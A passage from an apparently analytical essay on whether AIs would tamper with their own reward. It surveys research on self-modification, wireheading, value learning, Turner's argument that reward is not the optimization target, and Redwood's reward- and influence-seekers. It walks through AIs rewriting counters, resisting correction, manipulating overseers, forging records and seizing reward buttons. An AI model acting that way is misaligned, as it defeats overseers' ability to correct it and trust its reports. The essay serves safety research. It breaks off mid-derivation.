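Even an agent with the right goal might replace it with an easier one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse this possibility in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* by giving the agent complete freedom to rewrite itself. At each step, it chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function, or policy, that it will have at the next step.

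They define three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and predicts correctly that a changed version of itself will act differently. If $u_t$ is the utility function at step $t$, $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the totals they maximise are the expected values of

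$$\text{hedonistic: }\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\qquad\text{ignorant and realistic: }\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k).$$

The ignorant and realistic agents have the same sum but make different predictions about what will happen.

To apply the definitions to cancer, let utility be the share of each month's patients that the AI cures. Honest work cures 60% of them, and the discount factor is 0.9. The AI can replace this utility function with one that always returns 1. It would still treat patients in the month it made the change, but suppose it cured nobody after that.

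| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, a utility function that always returns 1 gives the highest total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so switching to that function is always optimal. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, and might damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

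Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself, if it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. This matters for safety because an agent that has a safe optimal policy may not follow it.

Alexander's AI behaves like the hedonistic agent. A planner that maximises observed reward, $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, is also hedonistic, because the reward function in place at each step scores that step. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent would rewrite its utility function even if it correctly predicted how its later self would behave.

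The theorem covers changes to the utility function but, according to a footnote, does not rule out changes to its inputs. The paper's example is a chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives. If the agent is realistic, it will refuse to replace this utility function with one that always returns 1, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins. For the cancer AI, it therefore matters whether the counter is part of the utility function or one of its inputs. If the AI's goal is a high number from an external counter, the theorem implies that it will keep this goal, which gives it a reason to rewrite the counter.

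The agent therefore refuses only if it judges the future by its present goal and that goal concerns patients rather than readings of its measure of success. The theorem covers only the first condition.

Eurisko, an early program described by Yampolskiy, shows what can happen without either condition. The computer scientist Doug Lenat built it in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules of thumb and goals. Lenat sometimes found that it had shut itself off overnight. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as highly as making discoveries, which meant it could succeed by doing nothing. On another occasion, a rule looked for highly rated rules and listed itself among their originators, which raised its rating. This resembles the anecdote that Alexander half remembered. Lenat responded by moving the code that judged success out of Eurisko's reach. Eurisko's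 failure is not evidence against the theorem, because the program did not evaluate plans in the way the theorem assumes.

### Goals that the agent is still learning

Goal preservation is useful only if the goal is right. Suppose engineers give a realistic AI a faulty rule that counts every remission, including repeats in the same patient, and then try to correct it. The AI will resist the correction because it makes the future worse by the faulty rule. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns may modify itself to stop learning, since it judges its later versions by its current values.

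Dewey proposed an agent that starts out uncertain about its goal. It has a pool of candidate utility functions, and its experience determines how likely each is to be the right one. For an action $a$, its expected utility is

$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible complete history and $U$ is a candidate utility function. The agent doesn't need to resist learning, because it already expects evidence to change the weights $P(U\mid h)$.

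But the agent's actions affect which evidence it will see. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong discussion of Dewey's agents, is about this problem. Suppose the cancer AI thinks the hospital is equally likely to want patients cured or kept comfortable. It can score 0.6 by pursuing a cure and 1 by pursuing comfort, but either plan scores 0 if the hospital wants the other goal. If it asks the doctors and follows their answer, it expects $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times1=0.8$. If it can talk them into answering "comfortable", and its learning rule accepts that answer as true, it expects 1, so it would manipulate them.

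A better learning rule would give no weight to an answer that the AI had produced itself. The two goals would then remain equally likely, and the AI would expect at most 0.5 from manipulating the doctors, compared with 0.8 from asking them honestly. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when agents have an incentive to steer their own learning in this way, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. So Dewey's agent is safe from this kind of tampering only if its designers get the learning rule right.

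### Yampolskiy's doubts

Yampolskiy's survey, published a year before Alexander told his story, lists an AI that turns the whole universe into memory to store an ever larger reward number. It also reports a consensus that agents able to predict the consequences of self-modification will avoid wireheading, but Yampolskiy thinks this consensus underestimates the difficulty.

Yampolskiy's main objection is that no real agent predicts perfectly. Even an AI that judged its modifications with 99% accuracy, which would be superhuman, would get one in 100 wrong. He argues that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would therefore go astray as soon as someone turned it on. This overstates the problem, because most decisions are not modifications to the agent's goals. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to deliberate carefully and study itself in detail before it changes anything.

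However, even a cautious AI could lose its goal over many modifications. If each modification has an independent 1% chance of ruining the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. An AI that maximises expected cures might still take the risk. A modification that speeds up its research by 10% but has a 1% chance of ending it multiplies expected cures by $0.99\times1.1$, or about 1.09, so the AI would make it, and might make many more like it. This supports Yampolskiy's conclusion that an agent could corrupt its goal while trying to serve it. It is weaker support for Alexander's story, because an accidental change need not produce a goal of maximising a counter.

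In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard responds to the general worry about inaccurate models by saying that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a good answer for gross errors, but it doesn't address a model that is accurate about almost everything and slightly wrong about what counts as a cure. An AI with that model could remain highly capable while pursuing the wrong result.

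Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent which fully understood its own design might conclude that its real goal was to fulfil goals in general, and then choose easy ones. In the 2016 paper's terms, this is a hedonistic agent, which values having its goals satisfied whatever they are. A realistic agent has no such higher goal, and understanding its design would not give it one. Engineers would need to know which kind they had built. They would also need to know how an AI that could edit its world model to show every patient cured would judge that edit. It will refuse if it judges by what its present model predicts for the patients, but accept if it judges by what the edited model will show.

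### Getting "cancer cured" into the system

The argument for refusal assumes an agent whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes this assumption explicit. It sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day, which may wirehead, and considers a future AI with this kind of utility function. Somebody has to build that function, and the word "cancer" doesn't refer to anything in a machine's model of the world until the machine or its designers link the word to something in the model.

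Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, which it matches to something in its learned model. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to find John Smith and his health in its model. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but admits that a specification may match nothing. It could also match the wrong thing. "Patients free of cancer" might match patients with clear scans, or dead patients as well as living ones. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares also uses the example of a superintelligence that has to cure cancer, and warns that a formal specification may fit human intentions poorly.

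An agent's utility function may no longer fit after the agent changes its basic picture of the world. Yampolskiy lists such cases as "ontological crises". Suppose the cancer AI first learns to recognise cancer as a visible tumour, and later models the body cell by cell. It then finds abnormal cells in people who will never fall ill, and has to decide whether they have cancer. Preserving the old goal doesn't settle this, because that goal is consistent with either answer.

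If the engineers teach the goal through examples or rewards, they face the ambiguity that Cohen and his co-authors described, because "patients recover" and "records show recovery" fit the training data equally well. An AI that learned the second goal might still be a realistic agent. It would refuse to change its goal, resist the engineers' attempts to correct it, and forge the records.

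## The case that training by reward does not create a desire for reward

An agent that plans for observed reward has a reason to rewrite its counter, and an agent that values cured patients has a reason not to. Engineers don't install either aim directly when they train a neural network; its aims come from the training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally tend to produce a system that wants reward. If he is right, reinforcement learning is unlikely to build Alexander's AI, though such an AI is possible.

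Turner believed the opposite when he wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning. He now thinks that reward works less like a goal and more like a tool that shapes the learner, and that what the learner comes to value depends on what it was already thinking when the reward arrived. In his example, a person goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". These thoughts are about friends and pizza, so the person comes to care more about both. Someone who had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would have strengthened that thought instead, and after enough meals might care mainly about reward.

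### One update in numbers

A small example shows how this works in a policy-gradient method. Suppose the cancer AI can do one of three things each month: run a drug trial, do nothing, or rewrite its counter. It stores a number $\theta_j$ for each action $j$, called a preference, and picks the action with probability

$$\pi_j=\frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\theta_i}}.$$

When it has taken an action $a$ and received a reward $R$, the training algorithm changes every preference by the rule

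$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j+\alpha R\,(\mathbf 1[j=a]-\pi_j),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $\mathbf 1[j=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. Let a trial pay 0.6, doing nothing pay 0 and rewriting the counter pay 1, with $\alpha=0.5$. In the first month the AI happens to run a trial.

| Action | Preference before | Probability before | Preference after | Probability after |
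|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a trial | 0 | 50% | 0.15 | 57.4% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 50% | −0.15 | 42.6% |
| Rewrite the counter | −10 | 0.00227% | −10.000007 | 0.00224% |

Rewriting the counter would bring the highest reward, yet it has become slightly less likely. Its reward of 1 does not enter the calculation, because the AI did something else. Averaged over everything the AI might do, the change in the preference for action $j$ is $\alpha\pi_j(r_j-\bar r)$, where $r_j$ is the reward for that action and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Because of the factor $\pi_j$, the average change is zero for an action with no chance of happening, however large its reward would be. Many real algorithms compare each reward with a baseline, so an untried action can become slightly more likely when the reward for another action falls below the baseline, but the reward the untried action would have brought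 still has no effect.

If the AI had rewritten its counter once in that first month, and the training algorithm had received a reward of 1, the probability of the AI doing so again would have roughly doubled, to about one in 21,000. If the algorithm had instead received the largest 64-bit number, a single update would have made rewriting practically certain from then on, unless the engineers had limited the size of each update, as they often do.

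At the starting probability of about one in 44,000, the chance that the AI attempts tampering at least once is 20% over 10,000 choices and close to certainty over a million. But real tampering would normally take several steps. If it needs ten unusual steps in a row, and the AI takes each with a probability of 1%, the probability of the whole sequence is $10^{-20}$, so it will almost certainly never happen by chance. If the AI understands its own computer well enough to take each step with a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole sequence rises to about one in a thousand. Lack of exploration is therefore good protection only while the AI knows little about how its computer works.

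The example also treats the three preferences as separate, but a real network's actions depend on shared parameters. Turner describes an animal that already runs from wolves, is then frightened by a bear, and so learns to run from large furry animals in general. Similarly, a network that has earned reward by editing test files might become more likely to edit its counter, even if it has never done so before.

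Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner replies that their conditions do not hold in the real world. One standard method keeps a table with a value for every state of the world and repeatedly raises the values of states that lead to high-value ones. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, this kind of learner would eventually set out to get it. People don't learn that way, and an AI that tried every action at least once, as the theorems require, would soon destroy itself.

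### Knowing what the button does

Turner's other main argument is about an agent that does understand its reward. Suppose engineers train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot works out that the button triggers an update to its own network. If it pressed the button itself, the update would strengthen button-pressing, and it would later spend less time collecting trash. A robot that already cares about collecting trash would therefore leave the button alone. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, except that the training algorithm, not the agent, would make the change. Turner expects the same reasoning to lead agents to protect most goals, and he expects an agent to acquire one of these goals before it could come to value reward.

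For this argument to hold, the robot must have its goal and understand what the button does before it first presses it. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can predict how pressing it would affect it. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of the crib.

An AI that doesn't want reward might still seize the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, pointed out that such an AI would probably want to control the button so that people couldn't change its values. To an observer, this would look like the part of Alexander's story where the AI guards its counter, but the counter might never show the maximum.

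A common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for agents that aim at anything that always comes with reward. Suppose an agent in a maze earns reward only by reaching the exit, and the exit is the only red object in the maze. Agents that seek reward, exits or red objects will all score the same. Selection alone therefore gives no reason to expect the reward-seeker over the others, or to rule it out. It starts to favour the reward-seeker when the reward measures the task wrongly, because an agent that wants the real task done will then score lower.

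The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that wireheading, unlike many other kinds of reward tampering, is unlikely in practice because a model would have to learn to value the actual transistors that store the reward. During the cancer AI's training, the network has less opportunity to detect the voltage in a memory chip than anything else that changes with the count.

Hubinger disagreed with part of Turner's reasoning, however. Turner explained that people don't wirehead because, when someone licks a lollipop, the brain strengthens thoughts about the lollipop. Hubinger replied that this seemed to assume a brain too crude to trace an action back to the high-level goal behind it, and he guessed that advanced AI would do better. Turner denied assuming this. If training can trace actions back to goals, it will strengthen a goal of getting reward whenever that goal leads to an action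 that gets more reward than the actions other goals would have led to, but the goal must already be present in the network.

### Models that have read about reward

In 2022 Turner argued that a network has no thoughts about reward at the start of training, so there are none to strengthen, and that by the time it learns what reward is, it will have other goals. In 2025 he withdrew this argument for language models. They first learn to predict enormous quantities of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, so they already have the concept of reward when their training by reward begins. In the update rule, thoughts about reward therefore start with a much higher probability.

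He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he once did, for two further reasons. A model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue their reward, and may act that way because it thinks it is a clever AI. It has also been easier than he expected to get a language model to adopt the priorities people give it, and reward could be one of them.

But Turner does not count most of what people call reward hacking as evidence against him. A model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to do the task, but it has not tampered with the measuring process. Even written reasoning that a certain step will bring "higher reward" isn't decisive. The model might be using the word as shorthand for doing well, repeating something it read, or treating reward as a means to some other goal. Turner argued only against the fourth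 possibility, that the model values reward for its own sake. The distinction is fair, but it makes his view hard to test because all four possibilities can lead to the same behaviour.

### Learners that plan

The update in the table adjusts the policy directly. Other systems learn to predict reward and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward, so they can naturally be described as aiming at reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward and kill anyone in the way. But he doubts that engineers will train anything like AIXI, and he suspects that the important factor is how much of a system's computation goes into searching through plans while it runs.

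Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way he believes the brain does, thinks that even a planner of this kind need not want the reward signal. His 2025 essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* replies to David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. In their proposal, the reward would come from measurements such as heart rate or exam results, and user feedback would adjust how the system combines these measurements.

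Byrnes assumes an actor-critic system, in which one part proposes plans and another, the value function, evaluates them. The reward function responds only after the agent has acted, and its response corrects the value function for next time. The value function's estimate for a plan the agent has never tried can therefore differ from the reward the plan would produce.

Suppose the cancer AI's value function assigns 0.6 to running a trial and 0.1 to rewriting the counter, because past plans that interfered with equipment ended badly. The AI runs the trial, although rewriting would bring a reward of 1. Suppose also that each experience moves the estimate halfway to the reward received. If the AI rewrote the counter twice for some reason, its estimate for rewriting would rise to 0.55 and then 0.775, and from then on it would prefer rewriting.

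Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug. Many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted, even though the experience would produce a high reward in their brain. Some people even change their brain's reward function to suit their judgement. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

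In the discussion that followed, Byrnes considered an agent that earns reward when someone presses a red button on the wall. He expects the agent to want the button pressed and to seize the button if it can. But it would not necessarily break open the wall and short the wire, even if it knew exactly how the button worked, because it would see that as destroying the thing it cares about and changing its own values. Another participant found this precarious. A dim agent would be content with videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and one slightly cleverer still might realise that it could go straight to the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the videos, because no reward follows them. Shorting the wire does produce reward, so the agent would be hooked once it had tried it, but he doesn't think that understanding the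 wire is enough to get it hooked.

That last claim depends on how the value function reaches its estimates. If it rates a new plan by its resemblance to plans that went well before, rewriting the counter may resemble vandalism and get a low rating. A value function that has learned to predict reward using everything the AI knows would rate rewriting the counter at 1 before the AI had tried it. More capable systems will probably predict reward better in general, which favours the critics of Turner's view. But training corrects the value function only on plans that the AI carries out, so it could be accurate about everything the AI usually does and still be wrong about rewriting the counter.

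Byrnes does not find any of this reassuring. An AI that earns reward when a user's step count rises could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one that earns reward for exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. If an AI escaped or edited its reward function, it would be too late to correct it afterward. He therefore expects an AI built on Silver and Sutton's plan to be indifferent to whether people live or die, and his argument does not assume that the AI cares about the reward number itself. *Foom & Doom 2*, another of his essays, predicts that failures of this kind will "come roaring back" in the next type of AI, whose reward functions engineers will write in code rather than ordinary language.

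### The reward-seeker

Other researchers think training may well produce a reward-seeker, a system that pursues reward or a high score for its own sake. Ajeya Cotra discussed this possibility in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023. Both distinguished an AI that wants reward itself from a schemer, which earns reward in training so it can keep some other goal and act on it later.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the case for expecting reward-seekers without assuming that reward is the goal by definition. Like Turner, it describes a network as containing many patterns of computation, each of which gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. It then compares how much influence different patterns would gain. For example, a coding AI's reward might be the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. A pattern that aims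 at correct code loses points when a test is faulty or the other model scores code oddly. A pattern that aims at reward adapts to both faults, so training favours it over the one the engineers intended.

The argument that an AI might learn to think about reward becomes stronger as the training becomes more varied. Other tasks don't reinforce a habit that works in only one kind of task, but working out what will score well is useful in all of them. It also works in tasks the AI has never seen, where it has no special habit to rely on. Something similar happens when language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorising each passage. Turner allowed for this possibility in 2022, when he noted that training on mazes and on sonnets might both strengthen thoughts about reward, while each strengthened its own specialised skills only in its own setting.

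But systems other than reward-seekers would also score well, including schemers and systems with a separate, narrower motive for each kind of reward function the developers use. If they use only a few kinds, a few motives may be enough, and acting on habit is quicker than working out what the grader will reward. Training also leaves most systems short of the maximum score, partly because they never try some of the tricks that would raise it.

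The outcome therefore depends on the starting point as well as the selection. Suppose that before training, a network is a thousand times more likely to develop an interest in the task than an interest in reward, and that training then favours the reward-seeker by a factor of 100. The odds are still ten to one against getting a reward-seeker. Nobody knows either figure for a real system. In his 2025 concession about language models, Turner in effect accepted that the first figure is smaller than he had thought, and the argument from varied tasks is a reason to expect the second to grow.

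"Reward" could also mean several things to such a system. Suppose the training computer uses one copy of the reward and writes another to a log file. An AI that values the logged number will do its tasks well as long as that is the best way to raise the number, and training will strengthen this motive. If it learns to edit the log, the edit won't strengthen the motive further, because training doesn't use the logged copy. By contrast, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes an AI that values the reward that training uses. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if its code failed the tests and the log showed a low score.

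This AI is similar to Alexander's, and it suggests an answer to Hubinger. It values whatever number plays a certain role in its training, and it becomes interested in particular transistors only when it discovers that they store the number. Training would have to produce a goal of that form, which may be more plausible for a model that has read how training works.

The AI's behavior also depends on the period over which it counts reward. It might care about its total for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Or it might choose each action only to maximize that action's return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If an action reduces reward by 0.5 now and adds 0.55 two steps later, it raises the episode's total by 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain counts for only about 0.45, so an AI that cares about return would not take the action.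 Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of a task, and in that case Redwood Research expects both kinds of AI to behave the same way. Neither would gain much from a counter that still shows the maximum next year, unless it regards its whole deployment as one long episode.

Redwood Research also describes an influence-seeker, which wants to remain in use and will give up reward to do so. It would leave its counter alone if tampering might lead the developers to withdraw the AI. Redwood Research counts both influence-seekers and reward-seekers as "fitness-seekers", its term for AIs that pursue either influence over the deployed system's behaviour or a close cause of that influence.

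*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that is easier to measure. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking but need not be reward-seeking by this definition, and a reward-seeking model may behave well. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. This is evidence against the view that training leaves a model indifferent to its grader. It is weaker evidence against Turner's view, because a model can care what the grader thinks of its work without caring more about a high score than about the work.

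### Competing predictions

Turner still predicts that ordinary training by reward will not turn a system into a reward optimizer on its own. He has said he would be proved wrong by a published result showing a trained system that chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, without having been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. He has made a separate prediction about the cause, which would require evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from what the model had read about misbehaving AIs.

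This is a demanding standard. A model that set its counter to the maximum in 60% of cases would not meet it, but would still worry its developers.

Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. It expects developers to notice reward-seekers fairly early if they do arise, because an AI that cares only about its current reward has little reason to hide what it did to get it. Developers could look for them with an "honest test", truthfully offering the AI full control over its own training inside an isolated system and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept even if it knows that the developers will retrain it afterwards, while Turner's trash-collecting robot should decline. However, the AI might not believe the offer, and training it to decline might only teach it to distrust such offers. Such training could also produce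 an influence-seeker or a schemer, which would be harder to detect.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) rates fitness-seekers as more likely than classic schemers but easier to defend against at first. Copies of a schemer share a goal that requires control of the world's resources, whereas each copy of a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its own current actions, and many fitness-seekers would take little to satisfy. Redwood Research still expects wildly superhuman fitness-seekers to pose an enormous risk. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

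These forecasts conflict less than their slogans suggest. Future models might study their graders closely and exploit every fault in the scoring, but never change the stored score, even when they could. In that case, Redwood Research and Højmark's group would have been largely right, Byrnes would see the specification gaming he warned of, and Turner's prediction would still hold. Alexander's story also requires that a model set its counter to the maximum when it can write to it and has no other use for a high number.

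### Rats, patients and people who refuse

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on the current. Rats with electrodes in certain areas pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour and soon stopped when the experimenters cut the current. In later experiments, some rats given only a short time each day to choose between food and stimulation chose stimulation until they starved.

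Results of this kind, which Alexander cites as evidence, show that a learner can keep triggering its reward at the expense of everything else once it has started. But Olds and Milner placed the rats on the lever, and put them back every few minutes if they did not press it regularly, so the rats did not have to work out where their reward was and go looking for it. The experimenters supplied the first attempt, which Turner and Byrnes think would usually be missing.

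Patients with brain electrodes knew what the device did. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave one man a button that stimulated his own brain. The man pressed it more than a thousand times in a session and protested when the staff disconnected it. A 1986 case report describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

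Her case supports both sides. She understood her situation and could not stop, which suggests that human intelligence does not reliably protect someone after the first experience. Her attempts to get a stronger current also closely resemble the behavior of the AI that wants higher numbers. Yet she asked other people to keep the device from her, which is hard to explain if reward was all she valued. A few seriously ill patients are weak evidence about minds in general. It is also unclear whether the current delivered the brain's equivalent of a reward signal. Turner says he does not know how pleasure relates to the error signal from which the brain is thought to learn.

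Most people who hear about the electrode don't want to try it. Alexander found this puzzling. Turner and Byrnes explain that people already value other things and judge the electrode by those values. A simpler explanation is that drugs and brain surgery are poor ways to get reward over a lifetime because they ruin health, work and friendships. An AI might not suffer these harms. Turner himself guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without the pleasure. He thinks reward is a secondary motive for people and probably will be for AI.

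The participant who questioned Byrnes about the wire suggested that people's attachment to real outcomes comes from evolution rather than from reward learning during their lives. If so, an AI that had only its own reinforcement learning would lack this protection. Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through the reward function, for instance by making heights frightening, and that the rest comes from a person's own learning. But he also says that nobody yet understands how the reward function makes people care about one another, so engineers could not copy that part into an AI even if he is right.

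## Would it want more memory?

In Alexander's thought experiment, the cancer AI rewrites its counter to show the highest number it can hold, then looks for more memory. Whether a real agent would look for more memory depends on exactly what it was maximising, and there are at least three possibilities.

The AI might be maximising the output of its present reward function. If that function returns a 64-bit whole number, nothing the AI does to the world can make it return more than 2⁶⁴ − 1, so adding memory would not raise its reward.

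It might instead be maximising the number in any register it can build, where a register is a piece of memory that holds one number. The AI in the story has this goal. Each added bit roughly doubles the largest number the register can hold, so an AI with this goal always has a use for more matter.

Or it might be maximising a quantity in the mathematical sense, which can be written in any notation. In the programming language Python, the seven characters `9**9**9` stand for a number with about 370 million digits, which would take about 150 megabytes to write out in binary. Adding three more characters gives `9**9**9**9`, a number with too many digits to store in all the matter in the observable universe. An AI that accepted such an expression in place of the digits could record a larger number with ten characters than Alexander's AI could by converting the Earth. If it had to keep to one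 notation, a little more memory would still help, because longer expressions could name larger numbers. If it could also choose the notation, it could make a single symbol stand for any number.

Only an AI that values written-out digits behaves as the story describes. Training can't show which of these goals an AI has learned, because no reward in training exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

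Whether the AI would want more memory also depends on how its planner stores predicted rewards. If it stores them in the same 64 bits as the counter, a full 64-bit register and a full 65-bit register both get the highest prediction, so the AI has no reason to build the larger one. A more flexible planner could infer that a larger register will hold a larger number, even one it can't yet represent. But it could also consider compact notation or infinity, and then the AI wouldn't need to take anything from anyone. Claim 5 therefore needs an AI that can value numbers beyond its present format but only counts them when every digit is written out, which is a possible but very particular goal.

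### What ordinary number formats allow

The same 64 bits can hold very different maximum values, depending on how the program interprets them.

| 64-bit format | Largest finite value | What usually happens to a larger result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned whole number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | It wraps round, starting again from 0 |
| Signed whole number | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | It wraps round, starting again from −9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
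| Floating-point number | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | It becomes infinity |

Overflow could spoil the AI's plan. Suppose its planner adds up monthly rewards as signed 64-bit integers. Two months at the maximum total 2⁶⁴ − 2, which overflows to −2. The planner would then rank two months of curing nobody, which total 0, above two months at the maximum. The AI would need to choose a smaller number or change how it adds.

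Switching from whole numbers to floating point raises the maximum by a factor of about 10²⁸⁹ without using more memory. The format also includes infinity, and an AI that writes infinity into its counter has no higher number to seek. Under the format's rules, infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. A one-in-a-million chance of infinite reward therefore has the same expected value as a guaranteed infinite reward, and holding the counter for a day is worth as much as holding it forever. A planner that followed these rules would have no reason to guard the counter. It might also act erratically, because so many of its plans would tie.

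Python comes closer to Alexander's description. Its whole numbers have no fixed size and can grow until the computer runs out of memory. If an engineer stored the reward this way, its maximum would depend on the available memory. But neural-network training usually uses floating-point numbers of fixed size.

In *AIXIjs*, an agent in a grid world can set its reward to JavaScript's largest safe integer, which leaves it nothing further to gain. It normally loses 1 for each move and earns 100 when a dispenser gives a reward. The agent looks six steps ahead. At first it explores in search of the dispenser, but it heads straight for the tile that lets it alter its sensors as soon as that tile comes within range. After that, it has no reason to do anything useful because "every action is bliss".

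JavaScript could have stored a far larger number, or infinity, in the same 64 bits. "Safe" means only that whole numbers up to that size remain distinct from their neighbours. But Aslanides gave the agent no way to write a larger number, and his grid world has no spare memory and no engineers who might reset the sensors. The agent's idleness is therefore weak evidence about what a similar agent would do in a world that had both.

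### Rewards without a ceiling

An AI that values ever larger registers may be unable to settle on a plan. Suppose it can add one bit a month and receives its reward only once, when it stops building and fills the register. After $n$ months the register holds about $2^n$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth

$$0.99^n\times 2^n=1.98^n$$

at the start. Another month of building always looks better than stopping, so the AI never collects anything. The same happens with any discount factor above one half. If the matter within reach is finite, the AI does eventually stop, but only after it has used everything it can get.

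*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, and points out that some of these have no optimal policy. To guarantee one, it requires a kind of continuity, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The register example breaks this condition. An AI that builds for a thousand months and then fills the register has the same history for those thousand months as an AI that builds forever, but the first gets an enormous reward and the second gets none.

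Unbounded utility causes a further problem when the AI is uncertain. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight, as in AIXI, a computable utility function has finite, well-defined expected values only if it is bounded. For example, the seven characters of `9**9**9` take up 56 bits, which reduces the weight by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁶, but the expression names a number with about 370 million digits. The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs produces, which grows faster than any computable function. The possible utilities can therefore grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum that defines expected utility does not converge.

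*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) reaches a similar result for an agent that has already acted and made observations. If some program could exceed any given limit on utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined. In the infinite case, curing patients and rewriting the counter could both have infinite expected utility, and the agent would have no basis for preferring one to the other.

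A real planner considers a limited set of possibilities, so it need not reach infinity, but tiny chances of huge rewards could still decide its actions. *AIXIjs* includes two agents that seek surprising observations, one with unbounded utility and one with bounded utility. Each time they revisit an empty tile, the chance that it holds a dispenser falls, but the value of finding one rises for the unbounded agent. Aslanides concludes that this agent is prone to pursue extremely unlikely outcomes. In one set of runs it explored about 73% of the grid on average, compared with 87% for the bounded agent. Part of the trouble was that his planner had to divide by the range of possible utilities, and an unbounded function has no finite range.

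This leads to another problem in Alexander's essay, an agent that anyone can manipulate by promising it an enormous reward. Before his AI had converted any cities into memory, a stranger could offer it a one-in-a-trillion chance of a memory register larger than the solar system, and it might accept. The AI would still be dangerous, but it might not gather memory as steadily as the story suggests.

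### A ceiling on each step

Theorists often avoid these troubles by capping the reward at each step. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent, for instance, could never receive more than 1. With such a cap, the AI can't raise its reward by adding memory, but it still gains by controlling the counter for longer.

Suppose the AI receives 1 at every step while it controls the counter and nothing after it loses control. Let $p$ be the chance that it keeps control from one step to the next, and let the discount factor be 0.99. Its expected total is

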